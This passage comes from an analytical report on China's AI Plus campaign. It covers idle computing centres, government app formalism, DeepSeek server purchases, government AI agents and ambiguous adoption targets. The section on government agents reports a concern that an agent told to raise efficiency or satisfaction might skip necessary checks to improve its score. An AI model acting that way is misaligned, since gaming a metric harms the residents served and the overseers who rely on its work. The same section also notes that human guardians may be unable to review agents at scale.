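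A threat to careers could work where advice did not, since career advancement is a large part of why officials build. But losses on a computing centre build up over years, and by then the official who approved it has often moved to another post. Officials would also have to agree on what counts as blind investment, and almost every city can cite a national plan that calls for investment in AI.

Sheng and colleagues had proposed a more mechanical rule in August. A locality whose computing centres fell below 40 percent utilisation would get a yellow warning, and below 30 percent a red one. The government would stop approving new centres there and cut the next year's bond quota. By the academy's figure, the country as a whole would already get a yellow warning. The rule would need an agreed measure of utilisation, because a locality's centres could be above 40 percent by the share of racks in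 use and below 30 percent by the load on their chips.

### Whether spare capacity gets used later

Building ahead of demand is not always wasteful. Extra capacity lowers prices, which lets people try things they could not have afforded, and if an owner goes bankrupt, someone else can use the building. Guo reports a price war among the smallest computing centres, which must be good for their customers.

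Makerspaces support this argument up to a point. The property developer Pan Shiyi admitted that China had too much property and called shared offices a good way to use it up. When a makerspace in an empty block failed, the city lost the subsidy and the block was empty again. *Business after the bubble* (Tian, 2016) reported that Tech Temple, a Beijing company, opened its fifth shared office in December 2016 and claimed that all its space was occupied. But Tech Temple had started in 2013, before the rush, so its success is evidence that a good operator could fill its own desks, not that anyone filled the desks other operators had left empty.

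The western computing centre is a harder test because chips lose value much faster than offices. Sheng and colleagues put the useful life of AI equipment at three to five years. If the centre's installed servers started at 30 percent utilisation and use doubled every year, they would be full in less than two years, while the chips could still earn money. If use grew by 25 percent a year, filling them would take more than five years, and the chips would be obsolete by then. National demand has grown far faster than either rate. Yet Guo's utilisation range for most centres of this type, published almost two years after the November 2024 count, was still only 25 to 45 percent, so most of the new demand seems to have gone elsewhere.

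Guo reports that some high-end chips can still sell for 70 percent of their original price after five years, so a city that bought those can probably wait for customers.

AI agents might eventually use some of the idle computing power. Guo regards distance as a serious problem, because a signal from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, and self-driving cars need an answer within a few. That delay would hardly affect an agent that spends several minutes on a task, and would not affect one that plans a factory's deliveries overnight. The harder obstacle is that popular AI models often do not run easily on the idle chips. A national network, begun in 2022, now links 578 pools of computing power, but combining chips from different makers still makes them much less efficient.

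## Field reports from government offices and state firms, from apps to AI agents

Government offices and state-owned companies can order their staff to use a piece of software, whereas a city that builds a computing centre has to wait for customers. A campaign from Beijing therefore has the most direct force in these workplaces, where the officials responsible for adoption often also report on it. Most of the evidence consists of field reports: journalists' interviews, officials' accounts of their own projects, and cases that Party inspectors choose to publicise.

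### Apps from every level of government

After the 2015 opinions, the State Council issued separate guidance on "Internet Plus government services". The guidance made the mobile phone an important channel for these services, according to *政务服务移动APP发展情况研究报告*, a study of government apps by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Lyu Dewen, a sociologist at Wuhan University, told China Daily's Zhang Yi (2025), in *Progress made in fight against formalism*, that each level of government went on to create its own apps for official work, many of them unnecessary or hard to use. He said some departments then ranked offices by app use, and certain apps would not let officials move to the next step of a job until they uploaded a photo.

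The Party calls this "formalism at the fingertips", where formalism means activity that satisfies inspectors without serving its purpose. In 2024 the Party's discipline commission publicised a case from the city of Qiqihar, which wanted to do well in an online vote for people's favourite cities. The city told its districts that at least 10 percent of their population had to take part. Some counties then gave each residential community a quota of 500 "likes" a day, and teachers uploaded photos to prove that their classes had voted.

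An app meant to reduce formalism could add to it. In 2019 the Central Propaganda Department released an app for studying Xi Jinping's ideas that awarded points for regular use. According to the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, users or their children soon found ways to collect the points without doing the reading.

In December 2023 the Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (2023) barred offices from forcing people to download government apps, setting installation rates or requiring regular logins. Apps could not have check-ins, points rankings or counters of time spent online, except for security and emergency work. Offices also had to close "zombie" apps that few people used. The following April, Shanghai shut its traffic police app and moved its services into a citywide app.

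Closures reached a much larger scale in 2025, when officials closed or merged more than 3,700 apps that were little used or duplicated others. The number of new government apps fell 93.3 percent from the year before, according to the Xinhua reporters Xiong, Liu and Wang (2026). The reporters do not say how many apps were still running, so the share that failed is unknown. The Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state body that runs farms and towns in Xinjiang, folded 32 apps into one, according to *数字政府建设发展研究报告* (2025), a report on digital government by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. But the academy warns that some mergers combine only the opening screen, so users still jump to separate systems and repeat the same steps.

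*Government Mobile Apps Get Standardized* (Lin, 2026) reports that the State Council's office issued stricter rules in February 2026. Counties and lower levels of government may not, in principle, develop their own apps for official work, and every such app must be filed with regulators before launch. The rules also repeat a 2023 ban on sign-ins, rankings and forced downloads, which suggests that the earlier ban had not ended them. The limits on developing apps were probably easier to enforce than the ban on forced downloads, because a regulator can easily spot a new app, while a supervisor can demand downloads in a group chat.

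### What worked

Many government services did move online successfully. Service halls, where people apply for permits and registrations at a counter, handled 86.9 percent of cases in 2017 and, by the academy's count, 31.4 percent in 2024. But the average hall handled about 1.45 million cases in 2024, three times as many as in 2017, although part of that increase may come from merging halls. Online services seem mainly to have taken on a large volume of new cases rather than replacing the counters. The government's e-government plan for 2021 to 2025 also listed approvals without an office visit as a success and noted that China had risen to ninth in the world on an index of online government services.

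Some systems also saved officials a lot of work. *Formalism eased for grassroots authorities* (Chen Meiling, 2025) reports on Cili, a county in Hunan, where a town employee said a report on population changes now took about two minutes. Two years earlier it had taken her most of a day, because she had to contact officials in all 19 villages. The deputy director of the county's data centre, who has an interest in the system's reputation, said it saved village officials about six days of work a month.

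The difference between Cili's platform and the apps Lyu described is probably the direction the data travels. In Cili, staff download records the county already holds. The apps people resented mostly made junior staff upload information, often the same information several times. Jiangxi province did something similar to Cili on a larger scale by sharing data between forms, and its pilot areas cut the number of forms from 326 to 112.

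The incentive resembles the one behind the surplus computing centres. Cui Jing, a professor of government in Beijing, told Chen that when higher levels of government assess lower ones mainly by documents, local officials polish the documents.

### The rush to DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a Chinese think tank's count of 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" DeepSeek by early March. If these were all provinces and prefecture-level cities, more than a fifth of such governments had adopted the model within about two months.

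Guiyang put DeepSeek into a chatbot, the city's complaints hotline and an emergency dispatch system that can recommend first aid. Beijing began offering an "AI civil servant" that answers questions about registering a company. Shenzhen trained its staff and assured residents that human teams would still be available around the clock.

State-owned companies moved just as quickly. By late February, Sinopec, PetroChina, China National Offshore Oil Corporation, Sinochem, CHN Energy and China Southern Power Grid had all completed private deployments of DeepSeek models, according to *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* (Li Jiaying, 2025). The week before, the state assets regulator had urged centrally owned companies to prioritize AI in their next five-year plans and spend more on it. Sinopec, however, was still only planning to use the model for seismic data, reservoirs and customer service.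 "Deployed" in such announcements could therefore mean only that the model was installed.

All this happened about six months before the State Council issued the AI Plus document, but the government was already calling for AI adoption. The state assets regulator had its own "AI+" initiative, and the premier had promised wide use of large models in his March 2025 work report. DeepSeek's models were open-source, so an office could announce that it had adopted one without developing anything itself.

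Futian, a district of Shenzhen, made the most detailed claims, which were reported in Sixth Tone's *As DeepSeek Expands, China's Cities Roll Out 'AI Public Servants'*. Futian had 70 AI "public servants" covering 240 administrative processes. The district said that customised documents took minutes to prepare instead of five days, and that the accuracy of sorting residents' requests rose from 70 to 95 percent. These figures date from the launch, so they don't measure how much staff kept using the systems. Futian also gave each AI system a human "guardian", who oversees it and is accountable if something goes wrong.

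### All-in-one machines

Many offices acquired DeepSeek by buying an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed, which let them keep their data on their own premises. The machines also suited a market where customers have long been reluctant to pay for software separately, as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, points out in ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*.

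*The latest notes on DeepSeek's all-in-one machine*, an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone (Zhao, 2025) translated in Ding's newsletter, follows the boom from the sellers' side. Early in 2025 customers bought from whichever supplier had stock. One leading manufacturer raised its asking price for a machine with Nvidia's H20 chip from 1.3 million yuan to about 1.5 million in two months, though most buyers still paid the lower price. Liang's *China's AI appliance chaos* reports that by May there were more than 100 DeepSeek-branded systems on the market, with a hundredfold price difference between machines running the full model and those running small, cut-down versions.

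The boom was over by the summer. Sales enquiries had fallen from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Tenders once worth tens of millions of yuan were now mostly worth hundreds of thousands, and came mainly from universities, smaller cities and local firms. Leiphone asked many people in the industry about repeat customers and found one case, a research institute that had bought two more machines.

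Zhao's sellers thought state firms, governments and financial institutions had mostly wanted to complete the task of deploying AI. Even the leading manufacturers sold supporting software with only 10 to 20 percent of their machines. That software connects the model to an office's files and procedures, so a machine without it may do little more than answer questions. In July a state-owned company in Guangdong published a tender of nearly 30 pages for a 400,000-yuan machine, but the purchase details took up six lines and did not specify the type of chip.

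One dealer had sold 20 or 30 machines in the first half of the year and knew of only one that a customer was actually using. The buyer, a trading company with hundreds of shops, wanted the machine for a specific job, customer service, and installed its own model to handle it. The company could count the savings, because an employee who used to manage one or two shops could now manage four or five. It expected to recover its costs the next year.

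Ding's headline describes adoption as shallow, narrow and slow, and the Leiphone article supports each description. Buyers used the machines mostly for document searches, office writing and question answering. Few customers followed the early adopters. Installation took time because suppliers often announced that a machine worked with an application about a month before it did. Adoption was difficult in hospitals, despite many possible uses. A machine might not support enough users at once for a large hospital, or might not connect to a small hospital's older systems.

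The article has its own bias because Zhao relied mostly on sellers, some of them under pseudonyms, who could observe orders much better than use. Repeat sales are also a harsh test after five months, since an office that bought a server in February has little reason to buy another by July unless the first is full. Some offices may have switched to a cloud model, and a hardware salesperson would count them as lost customers. But the missing software is harder to explain away, and it fits the dealer's story.

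One supplier said in July 2025 that a mid-sized model could run a small demonstration of an agent but struggled to run an agent reliably. Models have improved greatly since then, so this obstacle has probably shrunk. But an office still needs a reason to buy the machine and records in a form the model can use.

### Agents in government offices

At the end of 2025, government AI agents were still at an early stage, with many scattered trials and little use at scale, according to *政务智能体发展研究报告* (2025), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and Peking University. The report includes 32 cases submitted by governments and suppliers. Many are assistants that guide residents through applications, fill in forms and check documents before submission. Others sort hotline complaints, draft official papers or look for risks in data from cameras and sensors.

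A neighbourhood office in Yangpu, a district of Shanghai, uses an agent to match residents' records with the rules for benefits. When residents turn 60, the agent offers them a senior citizen's card. Community workers used to spend two or three weeks on calls and visits to check who still qualified for an old-age payment, and the office says this now takes a few days. Residents only have to confirm. The agent has changed how the office works, but it depends on the office already holding the records.

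Baoshan, another Shanghai district, reported that its assistant had received 71,000 visits by November 2025 and answered with 90 percent accuracy. The assistant logged only 35,000 rounds of conversation, so at least half of the visits involved no exchange. It also helped produce 31,000 application documents, which suggests that people found its help with forms at least as useful as the chat.

Chongqing uses agents to supervise officials as well as to help them. One agent reads districts' records of how they handled incidents and looks for answers that missed the point or problems that staff had not fully resolved. This could discourage box-ticking, because the agent examines what officials did instead of counting closed cases. But officials could also learn to write records that pass the agent's review. The academy and Peking University have a similar worry about the agents themselves. An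 agent told to raise efficiency or satisfaction might skip necessary checks to improve its score.

Government networks limit what these agents can do. For security, offices physically separate their internal networks from the internet, and most agents that serve the public run on the internet side. An agent may identify what someone needs to register a property, but it cannot look up the earlier records on the internal network, so an official has to step in and the agent goes back to working as an assistant, regardless of what its supplier calls it.

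The official guidance leans towards caution. In October 2025 the Cyberspace Administration and the NDRC issued guidelines on deploying large models in government. The guidelines encouraged offices to explore agents, but also called for departments to plan together and suggested that one place build a system for several others to reuse, which is a sensible lesson from the apps. The academy and Peking University proposed going further, with a rule that humans always have final responsibility and agents only assist. They also wanted managers to assess how carefully staff check an agent's work, so that people do not just sign whatever it produces.

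It is less clear whether anyone can do the checking once the volume grows. Futian's guardians may manage while the AI drafts documents for officials to read. But an agent that handles thousands of cases would work faster than its guardian could check, and the academy and Peking University concede that manual review may become unrealistic at that scale. The guardian would then be accountable for decisions that no person had examined.

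Agents could also multiply as apps did, leaving a district with hundreds that nobody maintains. Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, has a platform where civil servants can build agents for their own work. This is much cheaper than commissioning an app, and people who know the job may build better tools. But the February 2026 rules, as Lin describes them, apply to apps and mini-programs (small apps inside larger ones), so it is unclear whether an agent on a shared platform needs filing.

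The ban on installation quotas is also in tension with the AI Plus targets. Offices are not allowed to require a certain share of people to install their apps, yet the State Council wants agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent penetration nationally. Local officials who have to show progress towards that target have a clear incentive to set quotas under another name.

### OpenClaw and agents in companies

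Public interest in agents took off in China in early 2026 with the rise of OpenClaw, an open-source agent project, according to Xinhua's November 2026 report on agents at work. Large technology companies followed with workplace products such as Doubao Work, QwenWork and Kimi Work. Employees could now try an agent without waiting for their employer to buy a server, as they generally had to with DeepSeek.

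At the dairy company Mengniu, an employee with no programming background used a Tencent product to build an agent that helps diagnose sick cattle. It asks farm workers about symptoms such as fever and falling milk production, then suggests a diagnosis. The company said assessing a case at a farm now takes about two hours instead of a day and a half. The employee had worked on farms and knew which questions to ask. Few of the officials who bought all-in-one machines seem to have started with a problem they knew that well.

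Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the China Center for Information Industry Development, told Xinhua that data leaks, unauthorised operations and loss of control over agents were holding back large-scale deployment. An office that lets staff connect an agent to its files takes on all three risks. Zhong also said agents were not yet reliable enough for long tasks, which kept them out of many core operations.

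Xinhua's examples are a ZTE factory, Mengniu and an online cap seller. They include none of the energy companies that announced DeepSeek deployments in February 2025. A short news feature can cover only a few firms, so the omission is no evidence that those projects stalled, but the announcements alone don't show that they progressed.

### Showcases, scandals and ordinary offices

Field reports are the best evidence of how a mandate is carried out. The six-line specification in Guangdong and the teachers photographing their classes' votes would not have shown up in penetration figures. Like the histories of failed platforms, field reports are poor evidence of how common these practices are, but they overrepresent successes as well as failures.

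The academy collected the 32 government agent cases and presented those with notable innovation and results. An office that tried an agent and gave up would have had no reason to enter. Four of the six companies that the academy thanked for their help had also submitted cases. Some of the claims are also hard to interpret. An enforcement office in Beijing's economic development area says it cut the time for reviewing a lead from three hours to five seconds, but this is only one step of a case, and the office doesn't say how much faster it closes cases overall.

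The scandals that become public are selected differently. Inspectors investigated nearly 92,000 cases of formalism of all kinds in the first eleven months of 2024, up from 46,000 in 2023. The leadership had made formalism a priority, so inspectors looked harder and local authorities had a reason to find cases. Formalism itself probably did not double. Inspectors publicise a few cases, such as Qiqihar's, as warnings to other officials, and these are likely to be among the worst.

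Most offices probably look more like those in Datong, a city in Shanxi province. In March 2025 Datong still had 88 official accounts and apps, 54 of them on WeChat, according to a notice from the Datong municipal government (2025). All 88 passed the monthly checks, but the notice also lists late updates as a main problem on the city's websites and accounts.

The 2026 filing rules could eventually give a better picture, because they require offices to report the apps they discontinue as well as those they launch. If regulators published these closures with usage figures, and did the same for agents, outsiders could see what share of systems lasts more than a year or two. The usage figures would have to come from system logs, since offices have an incentive to overstate their own use.

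## Surveys of AI agent use and what a 70 percent penetration rate could mean

The State Council did not say what the 70 percent in its 2027 target is a share of, so even perfect usage logs would not show whether China had met it. Since August 2025, officials, research companies and consultancies have published adoption rates ranging from about 10 percent to more than 80 percent. Much of the difference comes from whom they counted and what they asked.

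### Possible readings of the target

The Chinese wording is looser than the usual English versions. A commentary in the trade newspaper China Electronics News (中国电子报, 2025) gives the target as a rate for smart terminals, agents "and other applications". It uses the same Chinese word for the rate in 2027 and 2030, so the "penetration rate" and "adoption rate" in the English translation are probably the same measure. The list is also open-ended, and an official could argue that it includes chatbots.

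If the State Council's targets refer to shares of China's 1.405 billion people, 70 percent is about 980 million and 90 percent is about 1.26 billion. By CNNIC's usual count, China had about 1.125 billion internet users at the end of 2025. On this reading, AI agents and devices would have to reach more people by 2030 than the internet had reached by the end of 2025.

If the State Council meant 70 percent of firms, someone would have to decide whether very small businesses such as noodle shops count. Official industrial statistics often cover only companies with annual sales of at least 20 million yuan, which leaves out most small workshops, where adoption is probably lowest.

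If the 70 percent target refers to devices, it could mean a share of sales or a share of all devices in use. Suppose a town has 1,000 phones, none with built-in AI, and people replace 250 of them a year. If 70 percent of the new phones have built-in AI, then after a year 175 phones, or 17.5 percent of the total, will have it. The town would have met the target for sales but fallen far short of it for phones in use.

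It is also unclear which part of the economy the figures describe. Sheehan asked a number of people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the percentages refer to the six fields or to the whole economy. Their answers varied, and most added that the text isn't clear. The choice may matter less than it seems, because industry, consumption and livelihoods together cover nearly every firm and household. Global cooperation, the sixth field, has no obvious population to measure.

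Counting agents and devices together makes a much bigger difference. The commentary in China Electronics News lists connected cars, AI phones and smart home products alongside agents under one rate, and it still calls 70 percent an optimistic estimate. Under a combined rate, someone who buys an AI phone counts even if they never use its AI features. If agents and devices must each pass 70 percent, the target is far harder to meet, because it depends on whichever spreads more slowly.

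The rate also depends on how much use counts. CNNIC counts any use in the past six months, which suits a survey of reach. A stricter rule might require weekly use, and many owners of AI phones would not meet it, since phone makers' assistants average less than six minutes of use a month. Three populations, two scopes, pooled or separate counting, and any or regular use already allow 24 readings of a 70 percent penetration rate.

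### What officials have defined since

The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, noted soon after the launch that there was no guidance on how to measure AI penetration. No ministry appears to have published any since, but officials have defined some of the things the rate counts. The May 2026 guidelines define an agent. According to China Electronics News, a series of national standards defines an AI terminal, sorts such devices into grades of intelligence and specifies how to test them. A regulator could use the standards to decide which phones and fridges are smart, but would still have to choose a minimum grade and a denominator.

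Chinese planners can define their targets precisely, as in a government plan for 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, which includes a note on each indicator. The rate for individuals, with a target of 85 percent, is the number of 5G phone users divided by the national population. Users count only if the billing system shows them using 5G network resources, so paying for a 5G plan is not enough. The rate for industry, with a target of 45 percent, is the share of large and medium-sized industrial companies that use 5G in their production or operations.

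These definitions still don't measure how heavily a company uses 5G, and they may count a person with two phone numbers twice. But outsiders can tell what the government promised and whether it delivered. The AI target may be vaguer partly because 5G networks had been running for years, while regulators had not defined an agent when the State Council set its percentages.

For factories, the industry ministry and seven other agencies chose targets that are easier to count. They want 1,000 high-level industrial agents and 500 typical uses by 2027, according to *企业级智能体技术与应用研究报告* (2026), a report on company agents by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the security company 360. Officials will have little trouble finding 1,000 agents, but that count will not measure how many factories use them.

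China may still adopt a national method for measuring penetration. Chongqing's plan promises to monitor key AI indicators in line with national arrangements, which suggests that the city expects Beijing to explain how. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng promised guidelines for classifying AI uses, Xinhua reported, and these would help define the numerator of a penetration rate.

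Sheehan does not think clearer wording would have made much difference. In September 2025 he described the percentages as "wildly optimistic, borderline impossible" and "more gestural than actual", partly because he saw no way to measure even a clearly written target. The 5G plan gives some reason to think a clear target could be measured. A ministry could ask a random sample of companies whether they use agents, as officially defined, and publish the results, much as CNNIC already surveys individuals about their internet use.

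### How many people use AI

According to the latest national count, reported in Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), more than 700 million people used generative AI as of the first half of 2026. That is about 62 percent of internet users and about half of the population, up from 42.8 percent of the population in December 2025. The newspaper does not name the organisation that produced the figure or say how recently a person must have used AI to be counted.

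Counts from different sources are hard to compare. China Electronics News reported that Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a conference in July 2025 that the number of AI users had doubled in half a year, from 249 million to 570 million. The first figure came from CNNIC's survey and the second from the data company QuestMobile, so although AI use was certainly growing fast, part of the increase may come from the change of source.

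None of these counts measures agent use specifically. The 700 million could include both people who asked a chatbot for a recipe and people whose agents book their business trips. China could therefore pass 70 percent on this measure while only a small minority has handed a whole task to an agent.

Surveys of particular services are too small to fill the gap. The statistics bureau's survey team in Qingdao asked 160 residents about AI in health care, and 47.6 percent had used it, mostly for health advice. Half of the medical institutions the team surveyed had introduced AI products. The team did not publish the number of institutions, but every percentage it gave for them could have come from a sample of ten.

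### How many firms use it

The survey that comes closest to the target is by Shaqiu, a Chinese research organisation. According to Xinhua, it found that 17.3 percent of Chinese enterprises were using AI agents at the end of 2024 and 40.3 percent in the first half of 2026. Xinhua does not report how many firms took part, how Shaqiu chose them or what it told them an agent was.

Shaqiu may have used a broad definition of agents or surveyed firms unusually keen on AI. By its count, more than one firm in six already had agents before DeepSeek released its R1 model, and more than a year before OpenClaw made agents famous in China. Official figures on a related question are also far lower. Economic Daily reports that by the end of September 2026, 10.6 percent of larger manufacturers were using large AI models to renew their business, and just over 30 percent were using AI of any kind.

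Today's agents run on large models, so the share of these manufacturers with agents should not be much higher than 10.6 percent. The official wording may leave out light use, such as an employee drafting emails. Banks and software companies have probably adopted agents faster than factories, but they would have to be far ahead to bring the average for all enterprises to 40 percent.

The IDC survey that CNNIC cites is even further from the official figure. It found that 47.5 percent of industrial firms used large models or agents in 2025, more than four times the official rate for larger manufacturers a year later, though the two populations overlap heavily. Research companies tend to survey firms that already buy technology, which may explain some of the gap, and a looser question may explain the rest.

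The published official adoption rate for AI of any kind has hardly changed. In March 2026 the industry minister, Li Lecheng, said that more than 30 percent of large industrial companies had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to RTHK's *AI 'is now at the core of China's industrial strategy'* (2026). In August the state broadcaster CCTV reported that the ministry had again given a figure of over 30 percent, this time for manufacturers. Economic Daily's figure for the end of September was still over 30 percent. Adoption may have stalled for nine months, or officials may have kept using the same round number while the actual rate rose but stayed below 40 percent. Either way, the change does not look like the jump in Shaqiu's survey.

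The most informative study of firms covers one city, Hefei, the capital of Anhui province. Wei Min's *智赋制造 提质升级* (2026) describes a survey of 200 large, medium and small manufacturers by the statistics bureau's team there. Of these firms, 33.7 percent owned AI innovations, with an average of about five each, and 44 percent said AI had cut their costs. The average saving was 7.1 percent, and about one in ten of the firms with savings had cut costs by more than 20 percent.

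These figures are more useful than a count of firms using AI because they cover what firms gained from it. But Hefei is a favourable place for such a survey because the speech-recognition company iFlytek is based there and the city spent 2.17 billion yuan on AI policies between 2021 and 2025. The share of Hefei firms reporting savings from AI is higher than the share of larger manufacturers nationally that use AI at all, which suggests that the city is well ahead, that its survey defined AI more broadly, or both.

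The Hefei figures also cover AI in general, not just agents. One of Wei's examples is a fibre manufacturer that uses image recognition to spot impurities and rough edges in its products. A factory can gain a lot from this use of AI, but image recognition needs no agent, so it would add nothing to a strict count of agents.

### The 80 percent figure

The NDRC does not seem to have published a definition for its figure of over 80 percent AI penetration in key industries. Xinhua reported the figure in a December 2026 article, which also includes a quotation from Wang Ruomeng that matches remarks Wang made at the press conference on 3 November. Xinhua's account of that press conference does not include the figure or explain it.

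The rate is unlikely to be a share of firms. Manufacturing must be one of the key industries, since the NDRC is building AI pilot bases for it. If manufacturers made up only a quarter of the firms in the NDRC's count and a generous 35 percent of them used AI, 95 percent of the firms in all the other industries would have to use it for the overall rate to reach 80 percent.

Two other explanations seem more plausible. The NDRC may have counted an industry as penetrated once some of its firms used AI, much as officials claimed "full coverage" for industrial internet platforms. Or it may have looked only at leading companies, which could easily produce a high figure. Economic Daily reports that AI has entered more than 70 percent of business activities in China's top-rated smart factories, but puts AI's penetration of key uses across larger manufacturers at 34.2 percent.

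The 80 percent figure could matter politically even without a definition. If officials in 2027 can point to a rate already above 70 percent, they will have less reason to commission a stricter measure.

### Agent washing

Some of what firms report as agents is older software with a new name. The technology research company Gartner (2026) uses the term "agent washing" for suppliers' repackaging of many traditional automation tools as platforms for building AI agents, which it says makes it hard for buyers to tell the difference.

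The usual candidate is robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed steps on a computer without making decisions. It can be excellent value. It might open each supplier's invoice, copy the total from the bottom right corner and paste it into the accounts. If a supplier moves the total to the top of the page, the program copies the wrong thing or stops. An agent doing the same job should look for the total, notice if it doesn't match the order and decide whether to ask someone.

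Many products fall between the two. The report by the academy and 360 defines company agents much as the regulators do, but the agent platform it describes also supports "workflow orchestration", a level below agents that reason. In a workflow, people usually fix the order of the steps in advance, and an AI model handles some of them. A company with a tool like this could truthfully tell a survey that it uses agents.

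Few people involved have a reason to object when a product is labeled an agent. Suppliers can charge more for it, managers can report that they have adopted one, and local officials can add it to their totals. A survey that only asks managers whether their company uses AI agents will tend to count any product the supplier called an agent. Gartner expects more than 70 percent of companies' agent projects to fail by 2029 because of agent washing, which seems a lot to blame on one cause.

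Surveys can also undercount agents, because a manager filling in a questionnaire may not know about the ones employees have set up on their own. This probably matters most in small firms without a technology department. Nobody has measured how large the overcounting or undercounting errors are.

### Having an agent and gaining from it

In the 2026 global technology report from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, 88 percent of organisations were incorporating agentic AI into their systems, but only 24 percent reported a return on investment across several AI uses, according to Xinhua. The sample is global, so these figures cannot be used as estimates for China.

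The two percentages measure different things, so the 64-point gap between them is not a failure rate. The 24 percent figure covers AI of every kind and excludes organisations that have earned a good return from only one use. The 88 percent may include organisations that have barely started.

Gartner's figures support that suspicion. Gartner found that only 17 percent of organisations had deployed agents, while 42 percent planned to within 12 months and another 22 percent the year after. These groups total 81 percent, close to KPMG's 88, so much of what KPMG recorded as "incorporating" may be planning and early trials. Gartner adds that fully autonomous agents cannot yet handle most company uses and still need people to supervise them.

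Returns from AI are also very uneven. The consultancy PwC surveyed 1,217 companies around the world for *乘智而上，向新而行* (2026) and found that the leading fifth captured 74 percent of the economic gains from AI. The average company in that fifth therefore gained about eleven times as much as the average company outside it. PwC considers Chinese companies nearly as well prepared for AI as the leaders.

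An index of Chinese companies' digital transformation by Accenture (埃森哲, 2026), another consultancy, rose more in 2026 than in any other recent year, as AI assistants and AI tools for research and customer service spread quickly. Very few companies reached the highest stage, where a firm has reorganised itself around the technology. All three consultancies sell advice on closing the gap between using AI and reorganising around it, so they have an interest in finding one. However, the official figure of 10.6 percent for manufacturers that use large models to renew their business also suggests that the gap exists.

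### One hundred firms, six answers

An invented example shows how much honest answers can differ. In a group of 100 firms, ten have no AI. The other 90 own at least one phone, computer or car with built-in AI, and 20 of them have no other AI. In 25 firms, staff also use a chatbot. Fifteen have an old automation program that the supplier now calls an agent. Twelve are testing a real agent that staff rarely open, and another 12 use one every week for a single job. The last six use agents in several jobs and have measured savings.

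| What counts as adoption | Firms that count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| An agent or any device with built-in AI | 90 | 90% |
| Any software sold as AI, including chatbots | 25 + 15 + 12 + 12 + 6 | 70% |
| Any software sold as an agent | 15 + 12 + 12 + 6 | 45% |
| A real agent, however rarely used | 12 + 12 + 6 | 30% |
| A real agent used every week | 12 + 6 | 18% |
| Agents in several jobs, with measured savings | 6 | 6% |

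Every row covers the same firms. Relabelling accounts for the drop from 45 to 30 percent, and if suppliers renamed more old software next year, the 45 percent figure would rise without any firm changing how it works. To raise the 18 percent figure, a campaign would have to get the 12 idle trials into daily use, which is slower than renaming software and harder to show an inspector.

The answer changes again if the survey counts people. Suppose each firm has 50 employees, and five in each of the 18 firms with regular use work with an agent every week. That is 90 people out of 5,000, or 1.8 percent. This rate could also understate what agents do. A survey that asked workers which tools they use might miss the ZTE agent that rearranges a warehouse overnight, because it has no user at the time.

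## Expert arguments over whether the Internet Plus record carries over to AI agents

Within days of AI Plus's release, experts began arguing over whether it would work. They disagreed more about whether the Internet Plus method, in which a signal from Beijing draws in local money and then private money, would work a second time than about how to count agents. Both sides made assumptions about budgets, investors and technology that can now be compared with fifteen months of evidence.

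### The case that it will work again

Official commentators describe AI Plus as the next stage of Internet Plus, which they consider a success. Zhang and Huo say the internet reached every part of production, daily life and governance in the ten years after 2015. They class both the internet and AI as general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, and expect AI to bring deeper changes. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, argued in *Promoting the Steady and Sustained Development of the "AI Plus" Initiative* (2025) that China's computing infrastructure, models and applications already provided a strong foundation for large-scale commercial use.

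Geopolitechs compared the pace expected by 2027 to the spread of the payment apps WeChat Pay and Alipay between 2015 and 2018. The comparison is demanding because it covers three years, while the 2027 deadline left AI agents about two years and four months. Even online payment had reached only 72 percent of the population ten years after Internet Plus began.

*The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), an article on the Chinese AI news site Synced, makes a more technical argument. It relies on a finding by the research group METR that the length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. The article argues that if agents reach 70 percent penetration by 2027, this progress makes 90 percent by 2030 a natural next step. But METR's measure of what agents can do doesn't show how many people will use them, which is what a penetration rate measures. The argument also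 assumes that the 2027 target will be met, though it is probably the harder of the two.

The commentary in China Electronics News is more modest. It describes the period to 2027 as a time to lay foundations and build examples that others can copy, with large-scale use coming between then and 2030. Chinese pilots usually work this way, but the schedule is hard to reconcile with a 70 percent adoption rate in 2027, which would mean that most potential users already had the technology.

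Sheehan made the most detailed optimistic case in September 2025, alongside a pessimistic one. He argued that some local governments have much more money than others. Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou are the centres for AI software start-ups, Shenzhen is strong in hardware, and Guangdong has a vast range of factories. These places could pay for early experiments and show which uses are profitable, and private firms would then spread those uses nationwide.

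The plan could also help without new money by giving officials political cover, since an official whose AI experiment fails has less to fear if the State Council asked for experiments. Opening up data might matter more. The State Council wanted data and copyright rules that suit AI development, and Sheehan thought judges might follow its lead when deciding whether companies can train models on copyrighted work. The National Data Administration, which is part of the NDRC, is responsible for turning data into an economic input like land or labour.

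Chinese developers of robots and automation often work close to the factories that would use their machines, so they can quickly test a machine on a production line, fix it and try again. Putting AI into industry is hard everywhere, but on this argument China is better placed to do it than any other country.

Optimists can also attribute the slump in private investment to government actions that have since ended. The government cracked down on technology companies from 2020, locked down cities in 2022 and blocked the wide release of chatbots for the first eight months of 2023. If those actions caused the slump, investors should return.

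### The case against

On 2 September 2025, Scott Singer, Sheehan's colleague at the Carnegie Endowment, predicted that China's plan to spread AI through its economy would not work. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, accepted that Internet Plus had worked but argued that it had depended on plentiful money. In the mid-2010s China was gaining an average of 238 new venture funds a year. Its share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017.

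By early 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen by nearly half from a year earlier. Singer put funding in the second quarter at $4.7 billion, the lowest in a decade. Sheehan's figures for Chinese AI companies show the same decline over a longer period. The last column gives the average amount raised per deal.

| Period | Deals | Money raised | Average deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 974 | $25 billion | $26 million |
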